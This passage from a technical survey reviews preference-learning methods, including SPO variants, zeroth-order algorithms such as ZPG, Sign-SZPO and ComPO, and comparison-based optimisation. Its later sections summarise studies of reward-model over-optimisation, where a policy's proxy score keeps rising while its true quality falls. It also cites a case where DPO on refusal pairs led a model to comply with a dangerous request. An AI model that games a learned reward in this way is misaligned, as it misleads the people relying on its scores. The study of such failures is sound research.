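where j runs over the comparisons, K is a bell-shaped weight and τ sets how close an index must be to t to count. OSPO then looks for the policy with the highest average of z log ĝ(h) + (1 − z) log(1 − ĝ(h)).

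A policy scores well if its index separates easy choices from hard ones. Suppose the first-listed answer wins 90% of the comparisons in one group and 60% in another group of the same size. If a policy gives both groups the same index, the estimated win rate is 75% for both, and the average log-likelihood is −0.56. If it gives them different indices, the estimates are 90% and 60%, and the average log-likelihood rises to −0.50.

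Errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only to second order, so halving them cuts their effect to roughly a quarter. "Orthogonalized" refers to this property. Kallus uses it to prove that, for simple policy classes, the error in the index shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and more slowly for more flexible classes. If the true curves are smooth enough, estimating the link does not change these rates.

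The regression does not have to produce an increasing curve. A policy that reverses every preference has the index −h, and a falling curve fits −h exactly as well as a rising curve fits h. OSPO can therefore return a policy that favours the worst answers. The fix is to check after training whether a higher index goes with more wins, and to flip the index's sign if it does not.

The curve also changes every time the policy does. Recomputing the index of every comparison after each step would be too slow for a language model, so Kallus stores up to 4,096 recent index values and outcomes. Some of these values come from earlier versions of the policy and are slightly out of date.

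### RSPO: ranking pairs of comparisons

Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and does not estimate the link. If a higher index means a higher chance that the first-listed answer wins, comparisons it won should usually have a higher index than comparisons it lost. RSPO looks for the policy that correctly orders the largest share of these win-loss pairs, which is called the AUC. Kallus proves that, for any increasing link, no index has a higher AUC than the true one.

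If the link is symmetric, every comparison can serve in both roles. Let s_i be the index of the winner over the loser in comparison i. Listing the loser first in comparison j turns its index into −s_j, so the two comparisons are in the right order when s_i > −s_j, or s_i + s_j > 0. Counting correct orders gives a step function with no useful slope, and Kallus replaces it with a smooth logistic loss:

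L_RSPO = average over all i and j of log(1 + e^(−(s_i + s_j)))

DPO with β = 1 minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−s_i)), so the only change is that each term contains two comparisons. Suppose a policy has s = 2 for one comparison and s = −1 for another. Under DPO, the second comparison has a loss of 1.31 because the policy's index favours the loser. When the two are paired, their sum is 1 and the loss is 0.31, because s is larger in size for the correct prediction than for the wrong one. Manski's method checks only whether each s_i is positive and ignores its size.

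With exact ranking, the error again shrinks at about 1/√n for simple policy classes, but it can shrink much more slowly for flexible ones. In one case Kallus analyzes, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO.

These guarantees do not cover the smooth loss used in practice. The index that minimizes the logistic loss is the log-odds of the choice, but when the link is not logistic, generally no policy has that index. The practical version of RSPO therefore partly relies on the assumption it was meant to remove. It is still as easy to run as DPO, and it draws B² terms from each batch of B comparisons.

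### Rescaling the policy to a KL budget

When the link is unknown, comparisons don't determine the scale of the utility, so none of the three objectives determines how far the policy should move from the reference policy. The trained policy may move far too little or far too much, and the engineer has to set the scale separately.

To do this, Kallus forms a family of policies from the trained policy π and the reference policy,

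π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − 1/β) · π(y|x)^(1/β)

and searches for the β at which the average KL divergence equals κ. A large β gives a policy close to the reference policy, β = 1 gives back the trained policy, and a smaller β exaggerates what training changed. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C one third each and training ends at 51%, 31% and 19%, a divergence of about 0.08. With a budget of 0.2, the search finds β ≈ 0.6, and the final policy answers A 62% of the time and B 27%. If training had ended with log-ratios half as large, the search would have found half the β and the same final policy.

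This step needs prompts but no comparisons, and the error it adds shrinks at about 1/√m with m prompts. The formula is hard to apply exactly to a language model because the rescaling runs over all possible answers. Kallus instead applies it to each token by mixing the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. The resulting distribution over whole answers is close to the exact one when the trained model stays near the reference model.

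### Two experiments with simulated choices

In the synthetic experiment, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among ten possible answers. A randomly chosen neural network defines the utility. Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons using the shifted link, trained policies with DPO and the three SPO methods, rescaled each policy to a KL budget of 0.2, and measured its average utility. He repeated this 1,000 times and varied s from 0 to 1.5.

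All four methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO's results worsened as s grew. RSPO's results held up under small distortions but worsened under larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO was hardly affected by the shape of the link, but OSPO did best at every value of s. Even the methods that make no assumption about the link lost a little at the largest shifts, because nearly even choices carry little information.

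The design favours SPO in one respect. The trained policies have the same architecture as the network that defines the utility, so realizability holds by construction. The design also gives each method the exact probabilities of all ten answers, which makes the rescaling step precise.

A second experiment used the language model Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on example answers. For each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the model generated two answers and a separate reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the utility and simulated choices from them, this time with gentler curves that reduce to the ordinary logistic link when s = 0. He trained the policies on the choices without giving them the scores. He then set a KL budget of 0.5 and used the reward model to score new answers.

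The four methods gave similar results with a logistic link. As the link became less logistic, DPO's average score fell more than the SPO methods' scores did, but the ranking among the SPO methods changed. RSPO was the most consistent, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy, which Kallus attributes to their more complicated training.

He asks readers to treat this experiment qualitatively because it is small. It had four repetitions and 64 test prompts, drawn from the same collection as the training prompts. Training lasted 100 batches of four comparisons, so each policy took gradient steps on at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. A longer run might favour OSPO, whose regression had little data, or might expose problems that did not arise within 25 parameter updates.

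### What SPO still assumes

SPO replaces a known link with an unknown one, but it still uses the same link for every comparison, so it cannot account for some prompts being harder to judge than others. Manski's approach can, but Kallus acknowledges that it generally gives too little information about the sizes of the utility gaps to determine the best flexible policy under a KL budget.

A non-zero triangle-curl does not show whether SPO would help. In the four-answer example, the curl comes from a non-logistic link, which SPO can in principle correct. But it can also come from a cycle of preferences, which no increasing link can explain.

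The other main assumption is realizability, which means that the network can express the best policy. If it cannot, the three methods may produce three different policies, each the best fit by its own measure. Kallus warns that a policy can then fit the choices well and still be poor after rescaling. His theorems do not cover this case, and they also assume that training finds the optimum of its objective, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

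### How far human choices are from logistic

Both experiments impose the distorted link, so they show what would happen if human choices followed it, not whether they do. There are reasons to doubt the logistic curve. Shah and colleagues quote laboratory work that rejected every specific curve it tried, and Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, cite studies from the 1960s and 1970s to support the view that such models can be too restrictive. But a large sample can lead to rejecting a curve even when its error is too small to spoil a policy.

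In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, contests between unrelated models matched the logistic product rule almost exactly. Under Kallus's link with s = 1.5, if model A beat B 56% of the time and B beat C 56% of the time, the log-odds of A beating C would be almost six times what the rule predicts. The Arena votes are nowhere near that distorted, but each result averages over many prompts and voters, which could smooth out an unusual link for individual answers.

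Makur and Singh's formal test fits utilities under a proposed link and measures how far the observed win rates are from the fitted ones. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest typical discrepancy that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Ignoring constants, 100 options with four comparisons per pair would be enough to detect a typical discrepancy of about five percentage points. Many preference datasets could not support such a test because they contain only two answers per prompt, compared once. Any link can fit an isolated pair, because there is no third answer to constrain the utility gap between the two.

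Even a perfect logistic fit may provide little information about evaluators. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources. An engineer creates such a dataset by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The fitted score of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of producing it to the weak model's, which does not depend on any evaluator's judgement.

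SPO also cannot correct the clearest departure from a logistic curve in the Arena votes, the unusually lopsided results between versions of the same model. Those win rates depend on which models are being compared as well as on the gap between them, so a single unknown curve would fit them poorly, as a logistic one does.

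## Finding a direction of improvement from comparisons alone

SPO still fits a policy to stored comparisons. Another group of methods instead changes the current policy slightly at random, has evaluators judge whether the changed or the unchanged version did better, moves the policy towards the better version, and repeats.

A policy network has d parameters. The average utility of its outputs, which Zhang and Ying call its value V, rises fastest in one particular direction, the gradient ∇V. For a small step of size μ in a random direction v,

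V(θ + μv) − V(θ) ≈ μ⟨∇V, v⟩

where θ is the current list of parameters and ⟨∇V, v⟩ is positive if v points less than 90° away from the gradient. If the changed version is better, v is probably a good direction to move in, and if it is worse, the opposite direction probably is. With two parameters and a gradient pointing east, the winning directions spread evenly between north and south on the eastern side. Over many rounds, their northward and southward parts cancel and their eastward parts add up.

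Progress is slow when the number of parameters, d, is large. If each entry of v is an independent standard normal draw, a step moves √(2/π), or about 0.8, along the gradient on average, but its total length is about √d. For a network with 6,000 parameters, that length is about 77, so only about 1% of the movement is in the useful direction.

### Dueling bandits and dueling convex optimisation

In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and observes only the result of that choice. In a dueling bandit problem, it chooses two options and learns only which one won. Yue and Joachims treated search engine tuning as a dueling bandit problem in 2009. According to Zhang and Ying, the 2009 work assumes that preferences are transitive and satisfy a triangle inequality, meaning that the best option's advantage over the worst is at most the sum of the advantages in between. Under these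 assumptions, comparisons are enough to find the most preferred option.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied the same kind of feedback for points in a continuous space. As Scheinberg and Xiong describe it, their method picks one coordinate at random, uses comparisons to search for the best value along it, and then picks another. The method requires the utility to have a single smooth, curved peak. Its speed depends on how quickly the evaluator's accuracy falls towards 50% as two points get closer in utility.

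The table gives the number of votes needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time, assuming a logistic link.

| Utility gap | Better point wins a single vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 108,000 |

An evaluator who was right 73% of the time regardless of the utility gap would need 11 votes in each row. With a logistic link, a gap one tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many votes. Near a smooth peak, the loss of utility is proportional to the square of the distance to the peak, so halving the distance reduces the gaps to a quarter and requires sixteen times as many votes per comparison.

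Saha and co-authors later named the problem dueling convex optimisation. An optimisation problem is convex if the function being minimised is bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one. Their method compares randomly perturbed points to estimate the downhill direction, then takes a step whose length does not depend on the slope. They first assumed that the evaluator errs at a constant rate, and a later version allows accuracy to depend on the difference in value between the two points.

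### ZPG: converting votes into amounts

DPO's derivation breaks down when actions have random results, as a robot's can. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, proposed an algorithm called ZPG for this more general case. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length one and add μv to the parameters, which gives a perturbed policy.
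2. Run both policies N times to produce N pairs of trajectories, with one from each policy in every pair.
3. Have M evaluators judge each pair, and record the share p who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory.
4. Apply the inverse link F⁻¹ to each share to estimate the gap in utility, and average the N gaps to estimate the difference in value between the two policies.
5. Multiply the average by (d/μ)v to estimate the gradient, and take a step in that direction.

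Suppose the perturbed policy wins 73%, 62% and 38% of the votes on three pairs. With a logistic link, these shares correspond to gaps of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the perturbed policy is better by about 0.33 on average. A single vote per pair would not work, because the share would always be 0% or 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap. A panel can also vote unanimously, so ZPG replaces shares that are too extreme with the share that the largest possible gap would produce.

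*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also relies on a known link. In Zhang and Ying's account, its method compares new trajectories with a fixed baseline trajectory and infers a reward function from the answers, then maximises that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin conclude that learning from comparisons is no harder than learning from rewards when the link is known. Their inferred reward is meant to apply to all behaviour, whereas ZPG estimates only the difference between two neighbouring policies and discards it after the update.

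Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG approaches a stationary policy, at which no small change would give a first-order improvement. After T updates, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The first term is the usual cost of searching in random directions, and it falls as the number of updates grows. The second comes from estimating each share with only M evaluators. The inverse link is curved, so errors in the shares do not average out and leave a bias. The third term comes from judging a policy by N random trajectories. Ignoring logarithms, halving the second term takes four times as many evaluators, and halving the third takes four times as many pairs.

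If the perturbation μ is too large, the straight-line approximation fails. If it is too small, the two policies are almost equally good, and dividing by μ magnifies the error in the estimated difference.

ZPG is guaranteed to bring the squared gradient below ε with a total number of votes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵, again ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies this upper bound by 256. ZPG could need far fewer votes in practice, but the bound gives little reassurance for large networks. A stationary policy may also be only a local optimum.

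The experiments used a small problem in which an agent moves for 20 steps on a grid of 25 squares. About half the squares carry random rewards or penalties, and each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy has one parameter for each combination of square and action, or 100 in total. At each update, 1,000 simulated evaluators judged each of 1,000 pairs. The table also includes a variant, ZBCPG, which perturbs only some of the parameters at a time. Each average return has a margin of 0.09.

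| Method | Logistic votes | Weibull votes |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 |

The Weibull link is asymmetric. If the utility gap is 1, evaluators choose correctly about 75% of the time when the better trajectory comes first and 71% when it comes second. ZPG and ZBCPG used the correct link in both columns. The other methods always assumed a logistic link, but their returns barely changed, so the wrong link did little harm here. Zhang and Ying attribute DPO's poor result to the random transitions and to the penalty that keeps its policy close to a weak reference policy.

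ZPG has only a small advantage with logistic votes, and it used a million votes for each update. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may make the method impractical, and suggest replacing human evaluators with AI models. A much smaller panel gave similar final returns, but the results fluctuated more during training.

### Sign-SZPO: counting votes

Sign-SZPO, proposed by Zhang and Ying a year later, does not need the link. It draws v from a different distribution but otherwise perturbs the parameters in the same way. The evaluator, however, sees a batch of D trajectories from each policy and picks the batch with the better average. If the perturbed policy wins most of N such comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of v. Otherwise, it moves them by the same amount in the opposite direction.

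Any increasing, symmetric link makes the better batch more likely to win, so the majority vote gives the right direction. ZPG with the wrong inverse link also usually gets the sign right but the size wrong. Zhang and Ying therefore describe it as Sign-SZPO with uncontrolled step sizes, which can make it overshoot or learn slowly.

### When the majority prefers the worse policy

A worse policy can produce the better batch. Suppose one policy always returns 1, and another returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second policy has a higher mean, 4, but a near-perfect evaluator who sees one outcome from each will prefer the first in about 60% of comparisons, because the second usually returns 0.

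More votes make this mistake more likely. With 101 single comparisons, the majority favours the first policy about 98% of the time. That policy does usually produce the better outcome, but the algorithm is meant to find the one with the higher mean.

Larger batches solve the problem. When the evaluator compares averages of two outcomes, the second policy loses only if both of its outcomes are 0, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it wins 64% of the comparisons. It wins 78% with batches of three and 92% with batches of five. As the batches grow, each average tends to get closer to its policy's mean, so the policy with the higher mean wins almost every comparison.

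The evaluator's noise also affects which policy wins. If choices between single outcomes follow the logistic curve, the second policy wins 56% of them even without batching. The evaluator almost always picks 10 over 1 but still picks 0 over 1 27% of the time, so narrow defeats count for less than large wins. With a straight-line link, the average vote depends only on the difference in means, so the better policy always has the advantage. Zhang and Ying point out that an evaluator with a step-like link makes fewer random errors but is more likely to favour the wrong policy, while one with a straighter link gives noisier votes that follow the means more closely.

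ZPG could avoid the mistake if the link were logistic and known. Inverting the link on a panel's votes would give a gap of 9 when the second policy returns 10 and a gap of −1 when it returns 0. The average is 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3, exactly the difference in means. However, only about one vote in 8,000 would go against an outcome of 10, so a panel of 1,000 would usually be unanimous and could not measure that gap. With a near-perfect evaluator, every panel is unanimous, and inverting the link gives no information about the sizes of the gaps.

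Zhang and Ying measure the problem with a quantity they call distinguishability, ε_D, which is roughly the smallest difference in value at which votes between batches of size D reliably favour the better policy. In their example, one policy always returns 1. The other returns 2 with probability q, and otherwise returns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The second policy is better by q on average, but an error-free evaluator comparing single outcomes prefers it more than half the time only if q exceeds 0.375. With a logistic link, the threshold is about 0.28.

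Zhang and Ying prove that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, ignoring logarithms, so halving the guaranteed threshold requires batches four times as large. Large batches demand a lot of evaluators. Someone comparing two batches of 20 would have to watch 40 runs of a robot and judge which batch was better on average, weighing each rare success correctly against many failures. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that most people may not be able to combine the results of a large batch accurately, and that smaller batches are therefore preferable.

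### Sign-SZPO's convergence rate and results

For Sign-SZPO, the average length of the gradient is at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

ignoring logarithms. ZPG's bound is for the squared length, so this one has to be squared for comparison. The first term then becomes Hd/T, the same as ZPG's. Giving up the size of the difference therefore costs nothing in this term.

The second term comes from counting only N votes. F′(0) is the slope of the link at zero, which measures how quickly the evaluator's accuracy rises as the gap grows from zero. It equals 1/4 for the logistic curve and is larger for a more expert evaluator. Halving the second term requires 16 times as many votes. The third term comes from distinguishability, and more updates or votes do not reduce it. Under the general bound on ε_D, halving this term requires batches 16 times as large.

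Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, which runs, and Hopper, which hops on one leg. All methods started from a network of about 6,000 parameters that imitated an expert, and trained for 1,000 updates. For each update, 101 simulated evaluators judged a single pair of trajectories. The table gives the average return of the final policies over 50 runs. The evolution strategy keeps whichever of two policies wins the vote. The reward-model method, DPO and ZPG assumed a logistic link in every column.

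| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic votes | HalfCheetah, linear votes | Hopper, logistic votes | Hopper, linear votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the votes changed from logistic to linear, ZPG's average return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on each. With linear votes, Sign-SZPO clearly outperformed ZPG on HalfCheetah, but their confidence intervals on Hopper overlap slightly.

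Noisier votes may explain part of ZPG's loss. The evolution strategy assumes no link, yet its return on Hopper also fell, by 415. The settings made the linear evaluators noisier than the logistic ones on close calls. Near a tie, as the gap between the options grew, the linear evaluators' accuracy rose only two-thirds as fast on HalfCheetah and four-fifths as fast on Hopper. The experiment therefore changes both the shape of the link and the amount of information in the votes.

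The results also provide little evidence about misleading majorities. The evaluators compared single trajectories rather than batches, but, as Zhang and Ying acknowledge, the robots' movements were mostly deterministic and the returns regular. In a separate test on a grid with random movements, Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best methods when the votes were logistic. With linear votes, ZPG reached a return similar to Sign-SZPO's but took longer. Each update in the grid test used 1,000 trajectories and 100 simulated evaluators.

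### ComPO: comparisons answered by a stored dataset

ZPG and Sign-SZPO need new judgements after every change to the policy. ComPO (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mechanism but needs only a stored dataset in which an evaluator has already chosen between pairs of answers. To compare a language model with a perturbed version of it, the algorithm computes how likely each is to write the chosen and rejected answers. The perturbed version counts as better if it makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

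The method targets a side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. When training lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the lost probability has to go to other answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also cite a case in which both answers in the pair refused a dangerous request, and after DPO training on such data, the model complied with it.

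Displacement seems to be worst when the model treats the two answers as similar. Other researchers have removed such pairs from the data, but Chen and colleagues argue that these pairs still contain useful information. They therefore use DPO for the clearer pairs and ComPO for the ambiguous ones. ComPO's test checks the two probabilities separately, so a change that lowers both does not count as an improvement.

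In the basic algorithm, each update tries m random perturbations and records one bit for each. It then looks for the direction that agrees best with all the bits, assuming that only a few parameters matter much at any point. If so, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of important parameters, but only logarithmically with the total number of parameters. This would be a large advantage for language models, which have billions of parameters. The practical version perturbs only the output layer and ignores small entries in the estimated direction.

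The convergence theorem assumes a smooth hidden cost that is lower for one version of the model than for another exactly when the first version wins the comparison. This condition is too strong. Take three versions that give the winning and losing answers the following probabilities:

| Version | Winning answer | Losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% |

Version 2 makes both answers more likely than version 1 does, so neither version beats the other, and the two must have equal cost. Versions 2 and 3 must also have equal cost, because neither beats the other. But version 3 beats version 1 on both counts, so it must have a lower cost, which is a contradiction. If the model's parameters can produce all three versions, no hidden cost fits the comparisons exactly, and the theorem is at most an approximate guide.

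Chen and colleagues report that the practical method improved on existing direct methods in tests with Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version, adds Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. It reports higher win rates even after adjusting for answer length, and changes in the probabilities of individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement. The extended method also samples new answers from the current policy, which are not labeled and are used only to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy and to adjust the step size.

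The comparisons need no evaluator, so they take only computing time, and repeating one gives the same result. But they rely on the old labels, so a perturbation that makes the stored winner more likely counts as an improvement even if the evaluator clicked the wrong button or the policy now writes much better answers that are not in the dataset.

### Optimisation without a utility

The methods so far assume a hidden function. Scheinberg and Xiong require only that the evaluator can rank any two points, with ties allowed, and that the rankings are consistent. They describe both the problem and its solution in terms of the ranking's geometry.

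The preference level set of a point x contains every point that the evaluator finds exactly as good as x, like the contour line through x on a map. The normal direction is perpendicular to the level set at x and points towards worse points, so the opposite direction leads towards better ones. If a smooth utility exists, the normal direction is opposite to its gradient, but the definition does not require a smooth utility.

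Finding the normal direction in a plane is a search for the contour line:

1. From x, find a direction in which a short step leads to a better point and a perpendicular direction in which it leads to a worse one. A direction between them must run along the contour.
2. Test the direction halfway between them. If the new point is better, it replaces the better direction, and otherwise it replaces the worse one.
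3. Repeat. Each comparison halves the angle, so ten comparisons reduce 90° to less than 0.1°.

In d dimensions, the algorithm repeats this search in d − 1 planes and finds d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions that run approximately along the level set. Only one line is perpendicular to all of them, and a final comparison shows which way along that line leads to better points.

To find the normal direction to within an error of ε, measured as the distance between two arrows of length one, the algorithm needs at most

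(d − 1) · ⌈log₂(51√(d − 1)/ε)⌉ + 1

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table compares this with averaging the winning random directions, assuming error-free answers and very small steps. The figures for averaging are approximate.

| Dimensions | Error | Search along the level set | Averaging random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 127 | 140,000 |
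| 6,000 | 0.1 | 96,000 | 940,000 |

A search that chooses each comparison based on the last answer needs far fewer extra comparisons than averaging does to become ten times as accurate. Scheinberg and Xiong prove that no method can do much better, because finding a direction in d dimensions to within error ε takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. Even so, finding a single accurate direction for a network of 6,000 parameters would take 96,000 error-free comparisons. Sign-SZPO instead uses a rough estimate of the direction at each update.

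The step must also be short enough that the level set does not curve away before the test point. Scheinberg and Xiong measure this curvature with the regularity radius, the largest radius at which a ball can touch the level set at x from either side without crossing it. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two points that are both at least as good as x is also at least as good as x. In that case, the algorithm can find a suitable step by itself. It tries steps in two opposite directions, and if both lead to worse points, it halves the step and tries again.

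Normal direction descent repeatedly estimates the normal direction and moves the opposite way. Its error, ε, is the distance between the current point's level set and the nearest optimum. An error of ε means that the evaluator considers the current point exactly as good as some point within ε of an optimum. If the search starts at a distance R from the nearest optimum, it needs on the order of R²/ε² direction estimates and, ignoring logarithmic factors, dR²/ε² comparisons. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. In the worst case, any method that moves only along combinations of the normal directions it has found needs at least on the order of R²/ε² estimates.

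These guarantees require convex preferences and a condition on how the regularity radius grows with distance from the optimum. They do not cover preferences over a neural network's parameters, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. They are better suited to problems with a few adjustable settings, such as tuning a medical device for a patient who can say which of two settings feels better.

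The answers must also be error-free, or wrong rarely enough that repeating the comparison can overcome the errors. Scheinberg and Xiong exclude evaluators whose accuracy depends on the size of the utility gap, because specifying their error rate requires a utility, and the optimisation problem is then no longer function-free. This excludes the Bradley–Terry model and every other model with a strictly increasing link, which are the noise models that make comparisons informative about utility.

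### Comparisons against exact values

In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) analyze how much an algorithm loses by seeing only comparisons of a convex function's values instead of the values themselves. They consider smooth functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most L. They measure a problem's difficulty with A = LR²/ε, where R bounds the distance from the starting point to a minimum and ε is the acceptable excess over the minimum value.

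Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs d√A comparisons, while earlier comparison methods needed either dA or d². In d = 100 dimensions with A = 400, d√A is 2,000, dA is 40,000 and d² is 10,000. The best methods that use exact function values also need about d√A queries. When A is between 32 and d², no method can do substantially better with either kind of feedback, so replacing each comparison with two exact values would reduce the number of queries by at most logarithmic factors.

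The dependence on √A instead of A was hard to achieve. Standard accelerated methods scale their steps by the length of the gradient, but multiplying a function by 10 makes its gradient ten times as long without changing any comparison. Richtárik and Mahran use only the gradient's direction. In each round, their method:

1. estimates the direction of the gradient from comparisons;
2. uses further comparisons to search for the lowest point along the downhill line;
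3. adds the new direction to a running sum of all earlier ones;
4. searches for the lowest point in the plane that contains the starting point, the point from step 2 and the direction of the running sum.

The running sum accelerates the method by carrying information from earlier rounds. If every search were exact, the excess after K rounds would be at most 2LR²/K², so 29 rounds would be enough for A = 400. Most of the proof deals with the errors from replacing exact searches with comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran note that an automated research framework called Long Tails concurrently listed a method with nearly the same bound.

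Majority votes preserve the accelerated rate when each answer is correct with at least a known probability above 50%. An evaluator with a logistic link does not meet this condition, because its probability of answering correctly approaches 50% as the compared points become equally good. The search then needs more and more votes per comparison as it nears the minimum, while an algorithm with exact values would need only two values per comparison.

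## What is gained and lost without a separate reward model

The advantage of comparisons over a hand-written reward is that nobody has to state the objective. Researchers developed learning from human feedback for control problems before applying it to language models, and later papers usually trace RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and co-authors. In that work, the algorithm still maximised a reward, but it learned the reward from comparisons instead of using a designer's formula.

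Direct methods such as DPO drop the learned reward model too. This should also save engineers a training stage and give the policy no fixed score to exploit. The evidence is good for the first gain but weak for the second.

### One fewer training stage

DPO removes reinforcement learning, the harder stage to run, whose result depends heavily on the algorithm's settings. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers. Across 13 combinations of settings, the largest increase in average reward ranged from 0.92 to 2.08.

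Even the best run fell well short of what was possible. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective raises the average reward by exactly

λ · [KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π)]

In the three-answer example with λ = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.27 and 0.31, so the gain is 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.31) = 0.29, which raises the average from 0.50 to 0.79. For the safety task, the largest possible gain is an estimated 2.76 over the range of divergences studied. GRPO, a newer algorithm, reached 2.12 at best. The reward model used for training also produced these figures, so they measure how well each algorithm raised the score, not whether the answers became safer.

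DPO replaces this stage with supervised learning on stored pairs, but it also needs tuning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO extensively and obtained much higher scores than earlier papers had. A comparison of the two approaches can therefore depend on which one the researchers tuned more carefully.

### Over-optimising a reward model

When a policy is trained for long enough against a learned reward, its score usually keeps rising after the true quality of its answers has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as a simulated evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy models with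 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

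best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, and the whole improvement is gone at d = 4. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

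Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. When the proxy score rises, the gold score then rises by half as much on average, so it never drops. A drop requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers, as with answer D in the earlier example.

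The simulated evaluator always picked the answer with the higher gold score, so its choices lacked the information about utility gaps that noisy human choices could in principle provide. This may explain part of the decline.

### The same decline in direct methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it does not train a policy against a reward model's score. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between winner and loser once their implicit rewards differ by one. They ran each method with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

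For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at the largest size, which fits the argument that its loss controls the distance from the reference policy better than DPO's does. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

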